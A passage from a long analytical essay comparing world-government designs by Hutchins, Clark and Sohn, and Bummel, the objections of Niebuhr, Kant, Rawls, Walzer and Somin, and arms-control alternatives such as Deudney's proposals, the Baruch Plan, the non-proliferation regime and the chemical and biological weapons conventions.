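Bummel's design is closer to the current UN. The General Assembly would keep one vote per state, and a World Parliamentary Assembly of up to 800 members would join it as the second chamber of a world legislature. Some laws would apply directly to individuals, and others would set goals for national parliaments to write into their own law. Passing a law would usually require a majority of three-quarters or four-fifths in both chambers, and a quarter of the world's national parliaments could still stop it by objecting within nine months.

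| | Hutchins and colleagues (1948) | Clark and Sohn (1958) | Bummel (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislature** | Council of 99, chosen by a directly elected Federal Convention | Elected General Assembly | General Assembly of governments and World Parliamentary Assembly, acting together |
| **Executive** | President, chancellor and cabinet | Executive Council without a veto | World Commission, which either chamber can dismiss |
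| **Courts** | Grand Tribunal of 60 judges and a Supreme Court of seven | International Court of Justice, World Equity Tribunal and courts to try individuals | International Court of Justice, with power to annul laws and rule against states |
| **Armed force** | Federal forces under the Chamber of Guardians, which also limits national militias | A World Peace Force, with all national forces abolished | No standing army; a Joint Security Committee of 30 can order the use of force |
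| **Taxation** | Federal taxes | A UN budget that the General Assembly approves and that also pays for the World Peace Force | A flat percentage of each member's national income |
| **Reserved powers** | Everything the constitution neither grants to the world government nor forbids to states | Nearly everything except disarmament and keeping the peace | Domestic matters, and any task a lower level can do effectively |

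Bummel sets each member's contribution at 0.75 per cent of national income and says this would have raised about $60 billion in 2016. That appears to be a mistake, because world income was then around $76 trillion, so the contributions would have come to about $570 billion. Raising $60 billion would require a rate of only about 0.08 per cent. The difference matters politically because the higher rate would be a major tax, while the lower one would raise slightly more than the UN system's total revenue at the time.

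Only the two older designs fully meet the federalists' own requirements, because they combine law that binds individuals with common control of force. Bummel's legislature could pass a law against nuclear weapons, but it would have to be enforced against nuclear states that still had their armies. The law would also be hard to pass. At the four-fifths threshold, 39 of the 193 states could block it in the General Assembly, however few people they represented. For laws with economic or budgetary significance, the supporting states would also have to account for two-thirds of budget contributions, so the United States and China could probably block these laws together, even though the formal veto would be gone.

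Clark and Sohn's plan has a different weakness at the end of disarmament. Suppose two rivals with 1,000 warheads each destroy 100 a year. If one cheats in the first year, it has 1,000 against 900, which hardly affects the balance, but if it waits until the tenth year and keeps its last 100, it has 100 against none. Gradual disarmament therefore makes the early steps fairly safe and leaves most of the danger to the last one. Clark and Sohn relied on inspectors and the Peace Force to deal with cheating, but a force without nuclear weapons, such as the one Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose, might be unable to confront a state that had kept some.

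### Why federalists think an advisory assembly too weak

Federalists fear that the states concerned would ignore an advisory assembly's recommendations, just as no nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a large majority of governments adopted in 2017. Alansari-Kreger, in *A Future United Nations Parliamentary Assembly at the Intersection of Nuclear Disarmament?*, concludes that a parliamentary assembly could achieve disarmament only if it had binding authority, which would require revising the Charter. Under this proposal, the assembly would first take a permanent seat on the Security Council and later merge with the General Assembly. It would also control the sites where warheads were dismantled, and these sites would have a legal status like that of embassies.

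Publicity may still influence an elected government, but a federalist would say that the most dangerous state is likely to be the one least affected by criticism.

Most federalists do not oppose an advisory assembly on these grounds. Bummel supports one as a catalyst for revising the Charter, partly because the General Assembly could create it by a simple majority and no permanent member could veto it. But the assembly would take no power from any state, which makes it both easy to create and weak.

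### Tännsjö's case for a democratic world government

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö set out a roadmap to world government in his book *Global Democracy* (2008) but has since rejected that roadmap as naive. In his article *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), he still holds that a world government with a monopoly of armed force could keep the peace, reduce the worst global injustices and deal with existential threats, especially climate change. He wants the government to answer to an elected world parliament, but he treats democracy as secondary to saving civilisation. As a total utilitarian, he counts the happiness of everyone who could live in the future, which gives humanity's survival great moral weight.

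Immanuel Kant warned that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result would be a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. Tännsjö accepts that this may be true of some subjects and thinks a world government should leave those alone. But he argues that it cannot be true of problems that no smaller government can solve. His argument shows only that smaller governments would fail at these problems. A world government might fail at them too, for the reason Kant gave.

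Tännsjö argues that nobody has established a world government, however desirable it may be, because the transition is itself a collective-action problem. Politicians stay in power by serving their own citizens, who do best when other countries make the sacrifices. No state wants to give up its army until it is confident that the others will do the same. A world government could provide that confidence by punishing states that cheat, but it would not have the means to do so until states had given up their armies.

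Tännsjö's argument is a good answer to the optimism of some earlier federalists. When Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, the Chicago committee's secretary, was asked in 1946 whether world government was possible, he replied, "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible" (The Great Ideas, *The Making of World Government*, 2023). But something can be necessary and still not happen, and if Tännsjö is right, the free-riding that makes a world government necessary also prevents states from creating it.

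Tännsjö's original roadmap had two tracks. The UN would create a parliamentary assembly, and states with safe borders would give up their national defences in exchange for security guarantees, while contributing some forces to a UN army under the Security Council. Eventually, voters would elect the assembly directly, and the assembly would make laws for the world and elect a government to replace the Security Council. Tännsjö now thinks this might take centuries, which is too slow to deal with climate change.

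He has therefore reversed the order and, as a last resort, hopes for an enlightened despotism. In an acute climate emergency, national representatives on the Security Council would seize power together, if possible with their governments' tacit support. The new government would deal only with climate change, including the resettlement of refugees, and no state could leave. Because it would ask people for large sacrifices, it would need legitimacy and would probably seek it by offering democracy, with a directly elected world parliament as the last step.

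Tännsjö sets two conditions for success: an active popular movement in the most influential countries, and no use of the veto. He thinks that a minority could be enough for the movement, since only 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians in one survey said they had joined the protests of the Arab Spring. He is "moderately hopeful" that the takeover will happen. (The political scientist Alexander Wendt is more confident still, and has predicted that a world state is inevitable.)

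The plan has a serious flaw besides the risk that the despots would refuse to step down. Members of the Security Council are diplomats whom their governments can recall, and they command no troops. Tännsjö concedes that the new government would at first have no forces of its own and would rely on powerful member states. But he says nobody could escape its rule because sovereign states would no longer exist. If the United States or China kept its army and could withdraw its help, it would still be sovereign in practice, and the collective-action problem would return. The Council's deadlock over the next Secretary-General gives little reason to expect its members to take over the world together.

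### Niebuhr's objection

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, argued in his essay *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that federalists had mistaken the effect for the cause. People obey a government mainly because they already belong to a community, with common loyalties and habits of trust, and only secondarily because the police might arrest them. A constitution cannot create that community, and a government has only limited power to hold one together. Force cannot replace it, because the police also depend on the community's support. Niebuhr did not think that fear of nuclear war would unite the world either. Fear of a common enemy has often united people, but the peoples who were supposed to form a world government feared each other.

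Lehman (1958) made a similar objection to Clark and Sohn's plan in a review of *World Peace Through World Law*. National laws work because citizens broadly agree on what government is for, and Lehman saw no such consensus internationally. He also thought the plan had disarmament backwards, since states arm because relations are bad and will disarm only once relations improve. He concluded that building consensus was a job for diplomats rather than lawmakers.

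Federalists have two main replies. One is that government can help create the community it needs. Bingham points out that several American colonies complained about losing their sovereignty before they ratified the Constitution, and a stronger national identity did develop afterwards. Tännsjö goes furthest, as he expects even a despotic world government to create a global demos, a people who see themselves as one political community and so accept being outvoted by one another. However, the American example is a weak precedent for the whole world, because most of the former colonists who made the decision shared a language and a legal tradition and had just fought a war on the same side.

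The other reply is that a government with few powers needs only a weak world community. People who disagree about religion, property and the role of the state might still agree that nobody should have nuclear weapons. This is a strong reply to the general claim that a world government needs a world community, but it defends some designs better than others. Niebuhr's objection is still very damaging to the Chicago draft, which would give a world government power over money, migration and monopolies.

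This objection is less damaging to Clark and Sohn's plan because their world government would cover few policy areas, but even such a government can require great trust. A state that lets a world body regulate shipping can change its mind later, but one that has given up its army may not be able to. Lehman considered complete submission on armaments the destruction of the state itself. Citizens would need to trust that strangers from rival countries would not misuse the only army left, and Niebuhr thought this kind of trust was missing.

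Bummel's plan requires the least trust, because each law would need the support of very large majorities and states would keep their own forces. It could begin with subjects most countries already agree on, such as reporting outbreaks of disease, and might build some of the missing community as countries use it. But it would have the most difficulty passing laws where rival powers disagree. Nuclear weapons are one of the clearest examples, and they are the danger that led Einstein and Clark to want a world government.

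## The case for keeping authority with sovereign states

Niebuhr and Lehman doubted that a world government could work. Other critics say it would be wrong or dangerous even if it worked, and that final authority should stay with states. These sovereigntists include nationalists, people who speak for former colonies, and liberals who dislike nationalism but think a single authority over everybody would be worse. They rely on four separate arguments, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

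### Self-determination

The argument from self-determination rests on a moral right:

1. A people has a right to govern itself under laws of its own making.
2. If outsiders can outvote a people and then coerce it, that people does not fully govern itself.
3. Nobody may therefore put a people under a world government without its consent.

*Perpetual Peace* (Kant, 1795) gives a classic statement of a state's right to govern itself. Kant describes a state as a society that nobody else may command, and compares absorbing one state into another to grafting a tree that already has its own roots. He also says that no state may interfere by force in another's constitution, even if the other is badly governed.

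Kant thought that people living without any law could rightly force one another into a state, but that states could not rightly force one another into a federation. According to the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), he believed that people with no laws gain even from a bad state, whereas citizens of existing states already have laws and rights, which a federation run by its strongest members might destroy. Forced union would be wrong even if it replaced a dictatorship, because people who want to be rid of a dictator may still not want to join a particular federation on its terms.

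The argument matters most to countries that won self-government recently. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and most of the members added since are former colonies. Some early plans for a world state were imperial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that in 1901 H. G. Wells imagined a world state with a civilising mission under Anglo-American leadership.

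The same entry describes two more recent positions. B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar of international law, argues that international institutions already form the beginnings of a global state with "an imperial character", which serves powerful states and transnational capital at the third world's expense. The political theorist Adom Getachew would guard against this kind of domination by changing the present system, with stronger sovereign states, regional federations and an economic order that redistributes wealth.

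Federalists can answer that former colonies have too little say now. The Security Council can give them orders, yet no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. A world legislature would at least let them vote. But the American political philosopher Walzer (1999), in *International Society*, expects a world federation to be wholly or partly an oligarchy as long as wealth and power remain so unequal, so former colonies might give up sovereignty for a vote that rarely changed anything.

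A country that freely joined a federation would be exercising its right of self-determination. But a single unwilling state could still build the weapon that the federation exists to prevent. Kleingeld quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's suggestion that the great powers could agree on a world state and then "compel other nations to join", and calls this process despotic. Unless federalists can persuade every state that could build such a weapon, they seem to have to choose between a voluntary federation with dangerous gaps and a complete one that overrides the right of self-government.

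### Pluralism

Societies disagree about religion, family, property and the purpose of government, and these disagreements shape their public institutions as well as private life. Walzer argues that a global state would have to command loyalty and develop its own political culture to last. He argues that it could not accommodate all existing differences, because some cultures and religions survive only if they keep some separation from everyone else. He thinks the danger is greater for groups than for individuals.

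A federation would leave more room for difference, but Walzer still has doubts about it. Its members would share a code of rights, and citizens could bypass their own governments and appeal to world courts. Eventually all the member states would probably become democracies. Walzer favours democracy, but he wants peoples to reach it through their own politics rather than under pressure from the centre. Groups that had no state when the federation began would also lack a secure place in it.

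Walzer also rejects full sovereignty, because anarchy regularly leads to war and conquest. He recommends a world of many centres, in which states share power with the UN, regional unions and international civic associations. If one centre failed, another might act, and each could copy what had worked elsewhere. Walzer admits that nobody would be assigned to stop a massacre, and that the world might wait too long. This weakness is even more serious for existential risks, because a failure could leave no survivors to learn from it.

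The strength of the pluralist objection to a federation depends on what the federation governs. The Chicago draft covered money and migration, on which societies reasonably differ. A ban on weaponised smallpox would do little to impose one view of how people should live. Climate change and AI are harder cases, because limits on emissions can affect what people eat and how they earn a living, and rules for AI could affect medicine, policing and censorship.

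Many states persecute minorities, so states do not reliably protect diversity. Some Indigenous theorists are wary of any state, national or global. Walzer concedes that a world federation might protect minorities well, as the American federal government sometimes does against local authorities. But citizens of a world federation could not turn to an international body or move abroad, as Americans can when their appeals at home fail.

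### Kant's warning and Rawls's use of it

Kant also thought that a world state would fail as a government. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, he warned that laws weaken with distance and that despotism ends in anarchy, an objection Tännsjö tries to answer. Kant preferred even a world of separate states, with its constant danger of war. He thought a despot keeps the peace by weakening everyone, and he hoped instead for a peace that rested on a balance among vigorous competitors.

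The liberal philosopher John Rawls adopted this warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with frequent civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. A government strong enough to stop any region from leaving may also be strong enough to oppress it, so weakening the government to prevent oppression may leave it unable to hold its regions together.

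Rawls's warning was about a world government with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. The Chicago draft fits this description quite well. Clark and Sohn's plan would leave most of those powers with states, but the warning still applies because the plan would transfer the most important one, control of the army. The warning applies less to Bummel's plan, under which states would keep their forces and an uprising against the world government would be less likely to become a civil war.

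Kleingeld thinks Rawls used Kant as a "theoretical short-cut" to avoid discussing a world federation properly. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant was warning against a single state that absorbed all the others, and hoped that states would one day form a federation voluntarily. Kant's text supports this reading well, since he recommends a league of states only as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, which he says states do not want. Still, if laws weaken with distance, they would weaken in a voluntary federation too.

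That claim looks less convincing now than in 1795. India has over 1.4 billion people, more than the whole world had when Kant wrote, and they speak many languages and follow several major religions. It has had a federal constitution since 1950 and has remained a single country despite insurgencies and a period of emergency rule in the 1970s. Size and diversity alone do not seem to make a federation fail. But a shared struggle against British rule helped to unite India, and a world federation would have no such history.

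### Exit, competition and experiment

In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Somin (2017), a law professor at George Mason University, opposes world government. He values having many states mainly because people can leave one for another. He also favours a strong presumption of open borders and calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world.

A single vote almost never decides an election, but a person who emigrates really does choose a different government. Somin calls this voting with one's feet, and argues that it gives people a much better reason to inform themselves. Competition for workers and investment also restrains governments and encourages them to copy successful policies, such as those of the fast-growing Asian economies. The example of freer countries can weaken oppressive governments too, as the West's example did in communist Eastern Europe. A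 world government would have no rivals to learn from or compete with, and nobody could leave it. (Somin also fears that it could become a permanent tyranny.)

A later version of the essay, for the Cato Institute, cites a proposed 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies. About 140 governments endorsed it, but Somin doubted that all of them would pass the necessary laws, and thinks a world government could have imposed the tax. How much this counts against world government depends on one's view of tax competition. Somin thinks it keeps governments efficient, while others think it deprives them of money they need.

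Exit is also less common than readers of the argument might assume. Fewer than 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the country of their birth, and many of those with the most reason to leave cannot afford to go or cannot find a country that will admit them. Somin accepts that a world government might remove some of these barriers, but points out that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders.

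Exit does not help with the dangers that most concern federalists, since nobody can emigrate to escape a nuclear winter. Competition may even make those dangers worse, because the two states in the earlier example race to gain an advantage over each other. If a federation dealt only with such dangers, its members could still compete over taxes, schools and immigration. Somin claims that a world government would be pointless unless it overrode the world's diversity, but societies with very different values may all want the same race to stop.

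The argument for letting states try different policies applies even to a federation with narrow powers. If a world regulator chose the wrong safety rule for AI or pathogen research, the mistake would affect every member at once. Letting members adopt stricter rules would help if the world rule were too weak, but not if it were so strict that it blocked research that would have led to a vaccine.

Somin recommends agreements among a few major powers instead of a world government. Each power would know that if it cheated, the whole arrangement might collapse. In the two-state race, a state that cheated would gain 1 in each round until its rival found out and began racing too, and would then get 2 in each round instead of 3. Cheating would therefore leave it worse off if the rival noticed quickly and the contest went on for long enough. This reasoning fails if the first round of cheating gives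 one state a decisive advantage or causes the catastrophe.

### Why an advisory assembly might still worry sovereigntists

Few of these objections apply to an advisory parliamentary assembly, because it could not outvote a people, command an army, impose a way of life or stop anyone from emigrating. Sovereigntists can reasonably object only that it might later gain such powers.

Somin warns that powerful global institutions could turn into "a world state in all but name", which might be more dangerous than an openly declared one because fewer people would notice it forming. The concern reasonably applies to a UN parliamentary assembly, since its campaigners openly hope it will eventually become part of a world parliament with binding powers.

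A UN parliamentary assembly could not give itself the power to make law. That would require an amendment to the UN Charter, and no amendment takes effect until two-thirds of the member states have ratified it, with each of the permanent five among them, so the United States or China could block it. Smaller states have no veto. Once 129 members had ratified an amendment, including the permanent five, it would bind the other 64 unless they left the UN. A small former colony therefore has more reason to fear being outvoted than a great power does.

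### The limits that sovereignty already has

Federalists often reply that no state has complete sovereignty today. Treaties restrict what governments may do with weapons and tariffs, and the Security Council can give orders to every UN member. In 2004 the Council required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The philosopher Thomas Pogge wants to divide final authority, so that states have the last word on some subjects and world institutions have it on others, with the means to enforce their decisions.

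Sovereigntists can answer that existing limits on sovereignty depend much more on consent than federal laws would. A government chooses which treaties to sign and can usually withdraw from them, but a federal law would bind even states that voted against it. The Security Council is a partial exception, but states accepted its authority when they joined the UN, and it still relies on them to carry out its orders. States have survived sharing some sovereignty, but that does not show that they should give up more of it.

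Dividing authority also means someone must decide which level of government handles each question. Tännsjö argues that a world government would need the last word on this, backed by sanctions, because states would otherwise ignore its decisions. Tännsjö intends this as a reason for a true world state, but it also supports the case for sovereignty, because if a world government could decide the limits of its own powers, those limits might not be very secure.

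### Subsidiarity and the growth of federal powers

Federalists reply to Walzer and Somin mainly by appealing to subsidiarity. They argue that very few problems need a world government, so its constitution could limit it to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps the most dangerous AI systems, and leave everything else to states. Most cultural differences would survive, and people could still move between countries with very different laws.

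Sovereigntists doubt that the list of powers would stay short. Subsidiarity can move powers up as well as down, because a central government can often claim that lower levels are failing. The listed powers might also be broad. For example, the Montreux Declaration's clause on scientific discoveries could today cover advanced computer chips and much of biology.

A federal government's listed powers can grow, as they did in the United States. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, had grown for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A world court could apply similar reasoning to a small laboratory or data centre.

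Somin argues that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis, and names the United States, Canada and Australia as federations whose central governments have gained power. Australia's federal government took over income tax from the states during the Second World War, and the states never took it back. A government created solely to prevent catastrophes would have many emergencies it could use to justify expanding its power.

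The best comparative evidence mostly supports Somin's claim that federations centralise. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) traced the balance of power in Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States over each federation's whole history. Centralisation was the dominant trend, but Canada was an exception, so Somin is wrong about one of his three examples. The study also found that centralisation had occurred mainly in lawmaking, not in public finance. This should worry sovereigntists more than a shift in taxes alone would, because their main fear is that others will make their laws.

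Evidence from six national federations cannot show exactly how a world federation would develop. It might resemble Canada more than the United States, because its members would have strong national identities and good reason to resist the central government. Bummel's proposed collective veto for national parliaments would also protect states against new legislation, but it might not protect them against a court that interpreted an existing law more broadly.

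A stronger central government does not always end freedom either. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism, the comparative research concluded that federalism remains an effective check on would-be authoritarians. Yet Dardanelli's *Federalism and Regime Change* reports that Pakistan's provinces appeared to have more legislative autonomy than the members of any continuously democratic federation in the comparison except Canada. In most federations that had changed regime, the central government still manipulated elections significantly. Member states can therefore have wide lawmaking powers and still be vulnerable to central interference.

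The evidence gives good reason to expect a world government's powers to grow beyond the original list, but it does not show that they would grow without limit. Federalists who promise a fixed list are probably promising too much. They would do better to argue that the benefits of a world government justify some growth in its powers.

### Whether self-government includes a right to endanger others

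Federalists can also use the argument from self-determination against its supporters. A country that engineers a deadly pathogen puts at risk billions of people who have no vote in its elections. The right of self-government is supposed to prevent people from being subject to decisions they had no part in making, so it does not clearly include a right to impose that risk on people in other countries.

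Kant came close to this view in a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*. He argued that a neighbour who shares no common law with me threatens me merely by being near, so I may require that neighbour either to join me under a common law or to move away. Countries cannot move away, and modern weapons let even distant ones threaten each other. Even so, Kant did not think states could force one another into a federation.

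Sovereigntists can accept that no state has a right to endanger the world and still reject a world government, because other states could respond with inspections, sanctions or, in an extreme case, force. Sovereigntists can also ask who would decide which risks were unacceptable, since power stations, air travel and medical research all impose some risk on foreigners. A powerful state could use the danger as a pretext. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq largely by claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors never found the stockpiles. Federalists would blame the same war on the lack of a common authority, because the two governments judged their own case and no court could stop them.

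## The case for binding limits on dangerous technologies without a world government

States could accept strict limits on a few dangerous technologies without creating a world government. Supporters of this approach agree with federalists that advice from an assembly would not stop an arms race, and with sovereigntists that a single world authority would be too dangerous. They want states to bind one another instead, so that no state could use the most destructive weapons quickly or on its own, and no world body would hold them.

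Daniel Deudney has worked out this position in the most detail, in writings that include *Going Critical* (2019). He writes mainly about nuclear weapons, which governments have been trying to control by agreement since 1946, so his theory can be compared with a long record.

### Deudney's alternative to a world state

Most nuclear one-worlders of the 1940s wanted a world state to control the bomb, but they feared that such a state would become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that none seemed strong enough to rely on.

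He avoids this problem by arguing that a body can keep the peace without an army. Nation states have armed forces partly because they have foreign enemies. A world authority would have no such enemies, so its members could design it without the means to threaten anybody. Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) clearly explains this reasoning, although Craig, who teaches international politics at Cardiff University, thinks it fails.

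Deudney believes the danger comes from how concentrated nuclear weapons are and how quickly a few people can use them. A ballistic missile can reach anywhere on Earth in less than an hour. In the interview *Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (Global Governance Forum, 2023), he compares this to filling a house with dynamite on short fuses and authorising someone to blow it up in certain circumstances. Jebari and Adler summarise his remedy as demobilising, separating and slowing down the means of destruction.

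He would start by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. The world's whole stock would roughly fill a school gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would draw up a complete inventory, stop making plutonium and cut back uranium enrichment.

The nuclear states would then dismantle every deployed weapon but keep the ability to rebuild some. Each would store what it needed to do so at isolated, heavily fortified sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's sites.

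This arrangement partly solves the problem at the end of Clark and Sohn's disarmament plan, where a state that secretly kept its last 100 warheads would face rivals with none. Under Deudney's plan the rivals could rebuild, so the cheat's advantage might last for months instead of indefinitely, if the fortified sites survived an attack. Having to rebuild weapons before using them would also give diplomats more time in a serious crisis. But the crisis could set off a race to rebuild, and generals would have a reason to start early, because the first state to finish would briefly have a monopoly.

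Several separate authorities would have to approve any use of a nuclear weapon. If each of three authorities would wrongly approve a launch one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly approve it only one time in a thousand. But if they all relied on the same faulty radar, all three could wrongly approve it close to one time in ten. The protection therefore depends on how independent the authorities' information is, as well as how many authorities there are.

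Deudney's other measures aim to make restraint part of ordinary politics:

- States would publish the results of their weapons tests, or test only together, and open their weapons laboratories to one another.
- Members would write matching restraints into their own constitutions, and leaders who broke them could face trial as individuals.
- Schools would teach the effects of nuclear war, and leaders would swear public oaths to uphold the agreement. Deudney even suggests that officials with nuclear responsibilities might occasionally watch an explosion from the minimum safe distance.

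The resulting union would have almost no army, and Deudney wants members to have an explicit right to leave. According to Jebari and Adler, he hopes that even the strongest states would come to rely on the union for their security. States would comply because the danger that had made them join would return if the union collapsed.

Binding limits without a world government are more plausible if nuclear rivals mainly distrust each other than if each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does. Deudney has some evidence that distrust is the main problem. Research since the 1980s suggests that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, so a large nuclear attack might be suicidal even if nobody retaliated. But a state does not have to fire a weapon to benefit from it. A government with ten hidden warheads could threaten rivals that had none ready,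 and the climate research gives it little reason not to.

Whether such limits protect anyone depends largely on timing. Other states can stop a violator only if they detect the violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator gets a usable weapon. Deudney's monitoring would speed up detection, and dismantling the weapons would lengthen the time a violator needs to get one. His plan does much less to help states agree and act quickly, because nobody would be in charge of responding.

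### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt at such limits came less than a year after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to prepare its position. The committee's advisers, led by the public official David Lilienthal, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Under its plan, the United States would disclose its atomic knowledge in stages. In a cover letter, the committee said that a mere promise to "outlaw" atomic weapons offered little hope of security. It preferred an international agency that would take over only the dangerous activities and leave nations and private researchers as free as possible.

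President Harry Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with these powers:

| Activity | What the Authority would do |
|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium supplies | Survey them worldwide and bring them under its control |
| Production of fissile material in dangerous quantities | Manage the plants and own what they produced |
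| Research on atomic explosives | Carry it out, with no one else allowed to |
| Research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power generation | License and inspect them, but leave them to nations and their citizens |

Baruch expected inspection to be easier if only the Authority could lawfully own and run plants that could make bomb material. Anybody else's plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to work out what each government intended. The Authority would also do the world's most advanced atomic research, so that its staff could recognise misuse.

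The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no one country had them all, but each host government could seize the plants on its own territory. Baruch estimated that a state starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, whereas a state that seized a plant might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. So the plan's improvement in detection would be partly offset by a shorter *b*.

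That was Baruch's main reason for excluding the veto. He wanted immediate and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its staff, and he suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the Nuremberg tribunal was doing. Under the UN Charter, any of the permanent five could veto a penalty, which could make *r* infinite in the timing condition. Baruch proposed removing the veto for these offences only. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate between a violation and a bomb, and that no state should be able to use the veto to protect itself after breaking a solemn promise.

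The United States would wait until the control system was working and the penalties were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of the existing ones and handed over its full knowledge. Until then, it would be the only country with atomic weapons.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each government had chosen the order that was safer for itself. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs while the Soviet Union could still have been building some in secret, as it was.

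Documents from Stalin's files show how the Soviet leaders handled the negotiations. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. Two weeks later, in October, Molotov denounced the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's framework, where a Soviet veto would presumably have applied.

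Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Decades later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The veto proposal made acceptance even less likely. Craig points out that American officials knew about the Soviet programme and Stalin knew this, so agreeing would have exposed his country to punishment it could not block. The inspectors, and any troops behind them, would have come mainly from the United States and its allies.

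The American government was hardly more willing to take risks. Craig argues that Truman had effectively abandoned international control after revelations of Soviet atomic spying, and that the plan served to put the blame on Moscow. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff did not think even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating was good enough.

On 30 December the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

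Craig concludes that neither government would have disarmed for anything less than a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war. Both governments did reject a weaker arrangement, but nothing in the record suggests that they would have accepted a stronger one. Stalin refused because he expected Americans to run the Authority, and he would have had even more reason to refuse a world government he expected them to run.

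The plan's failure is also an imperfect test of Deudney's theory, because the Authority would have owned the world's dangerous plants and monopolised research on explosives, and Deudney wants to avoid concentrating so much power in one body. The plan does show that the order of disarmament can matter as much as the final design. Deudney's scheme would face the same difficulty, since some state would have to be the first to dismantle its weapons and trust the monitoring.

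### Nuclear safeguards and North Korea

Later agreements required less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, while other members promised never to acquire any. Governments and companies own their nuclear plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to keep *d* shorter than *b* by aiming to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

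The IAEA's inspection system works best at sites that governments declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites without discovering a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency has since asked states to accept broader inspections, but they can refuse.

Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine now. Deudney points out that many countries could build a bomb but have chosen not to, and that several have given up weapons or weapons programmes. Safeguards probably helped, because a government is more willing to hold back if it can check that its neighbours are doing so. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also mattered, and it is hard to separate the effects of the three.

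North Korea is the clearest failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. It announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States, and left in January 2003. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

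More warning time helps only if someone is able and willing to use it. Other states had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal and its test, and they had detected the problem a decade earlier. Their response failed because the United States, China and North Korea's neighbours disagreed about how much pressure to apply, and because a war could have killed a great many people in South Korea.

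The United States and Israel went outside the inspection system in June 2025 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In February 2026, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, was still calling on Iran to let inspectors back into the most important ones. Richard Falk, who supports a UN parliamentary assembly, has a more basic objection to the non-proliferation system, which he calls "nuclear apartheid". He says it depends on the power of leading states instead of on law. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament, but no one can make them do it.

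### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto an investigation of itself. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, then ran the enormous programme that Jebari and Adler describe. Members spent years discussing an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and worried that they would expose commercial secrets.

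The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international supervision. But Syria joined in 2013, hid part of its arsenal and used chemical weapons again, and Russia repeatedly used its veto to shield the Syrian government. Inspectors made a large difference when governments were willing to disarm, but were much less useful against a government with a powerful protector.

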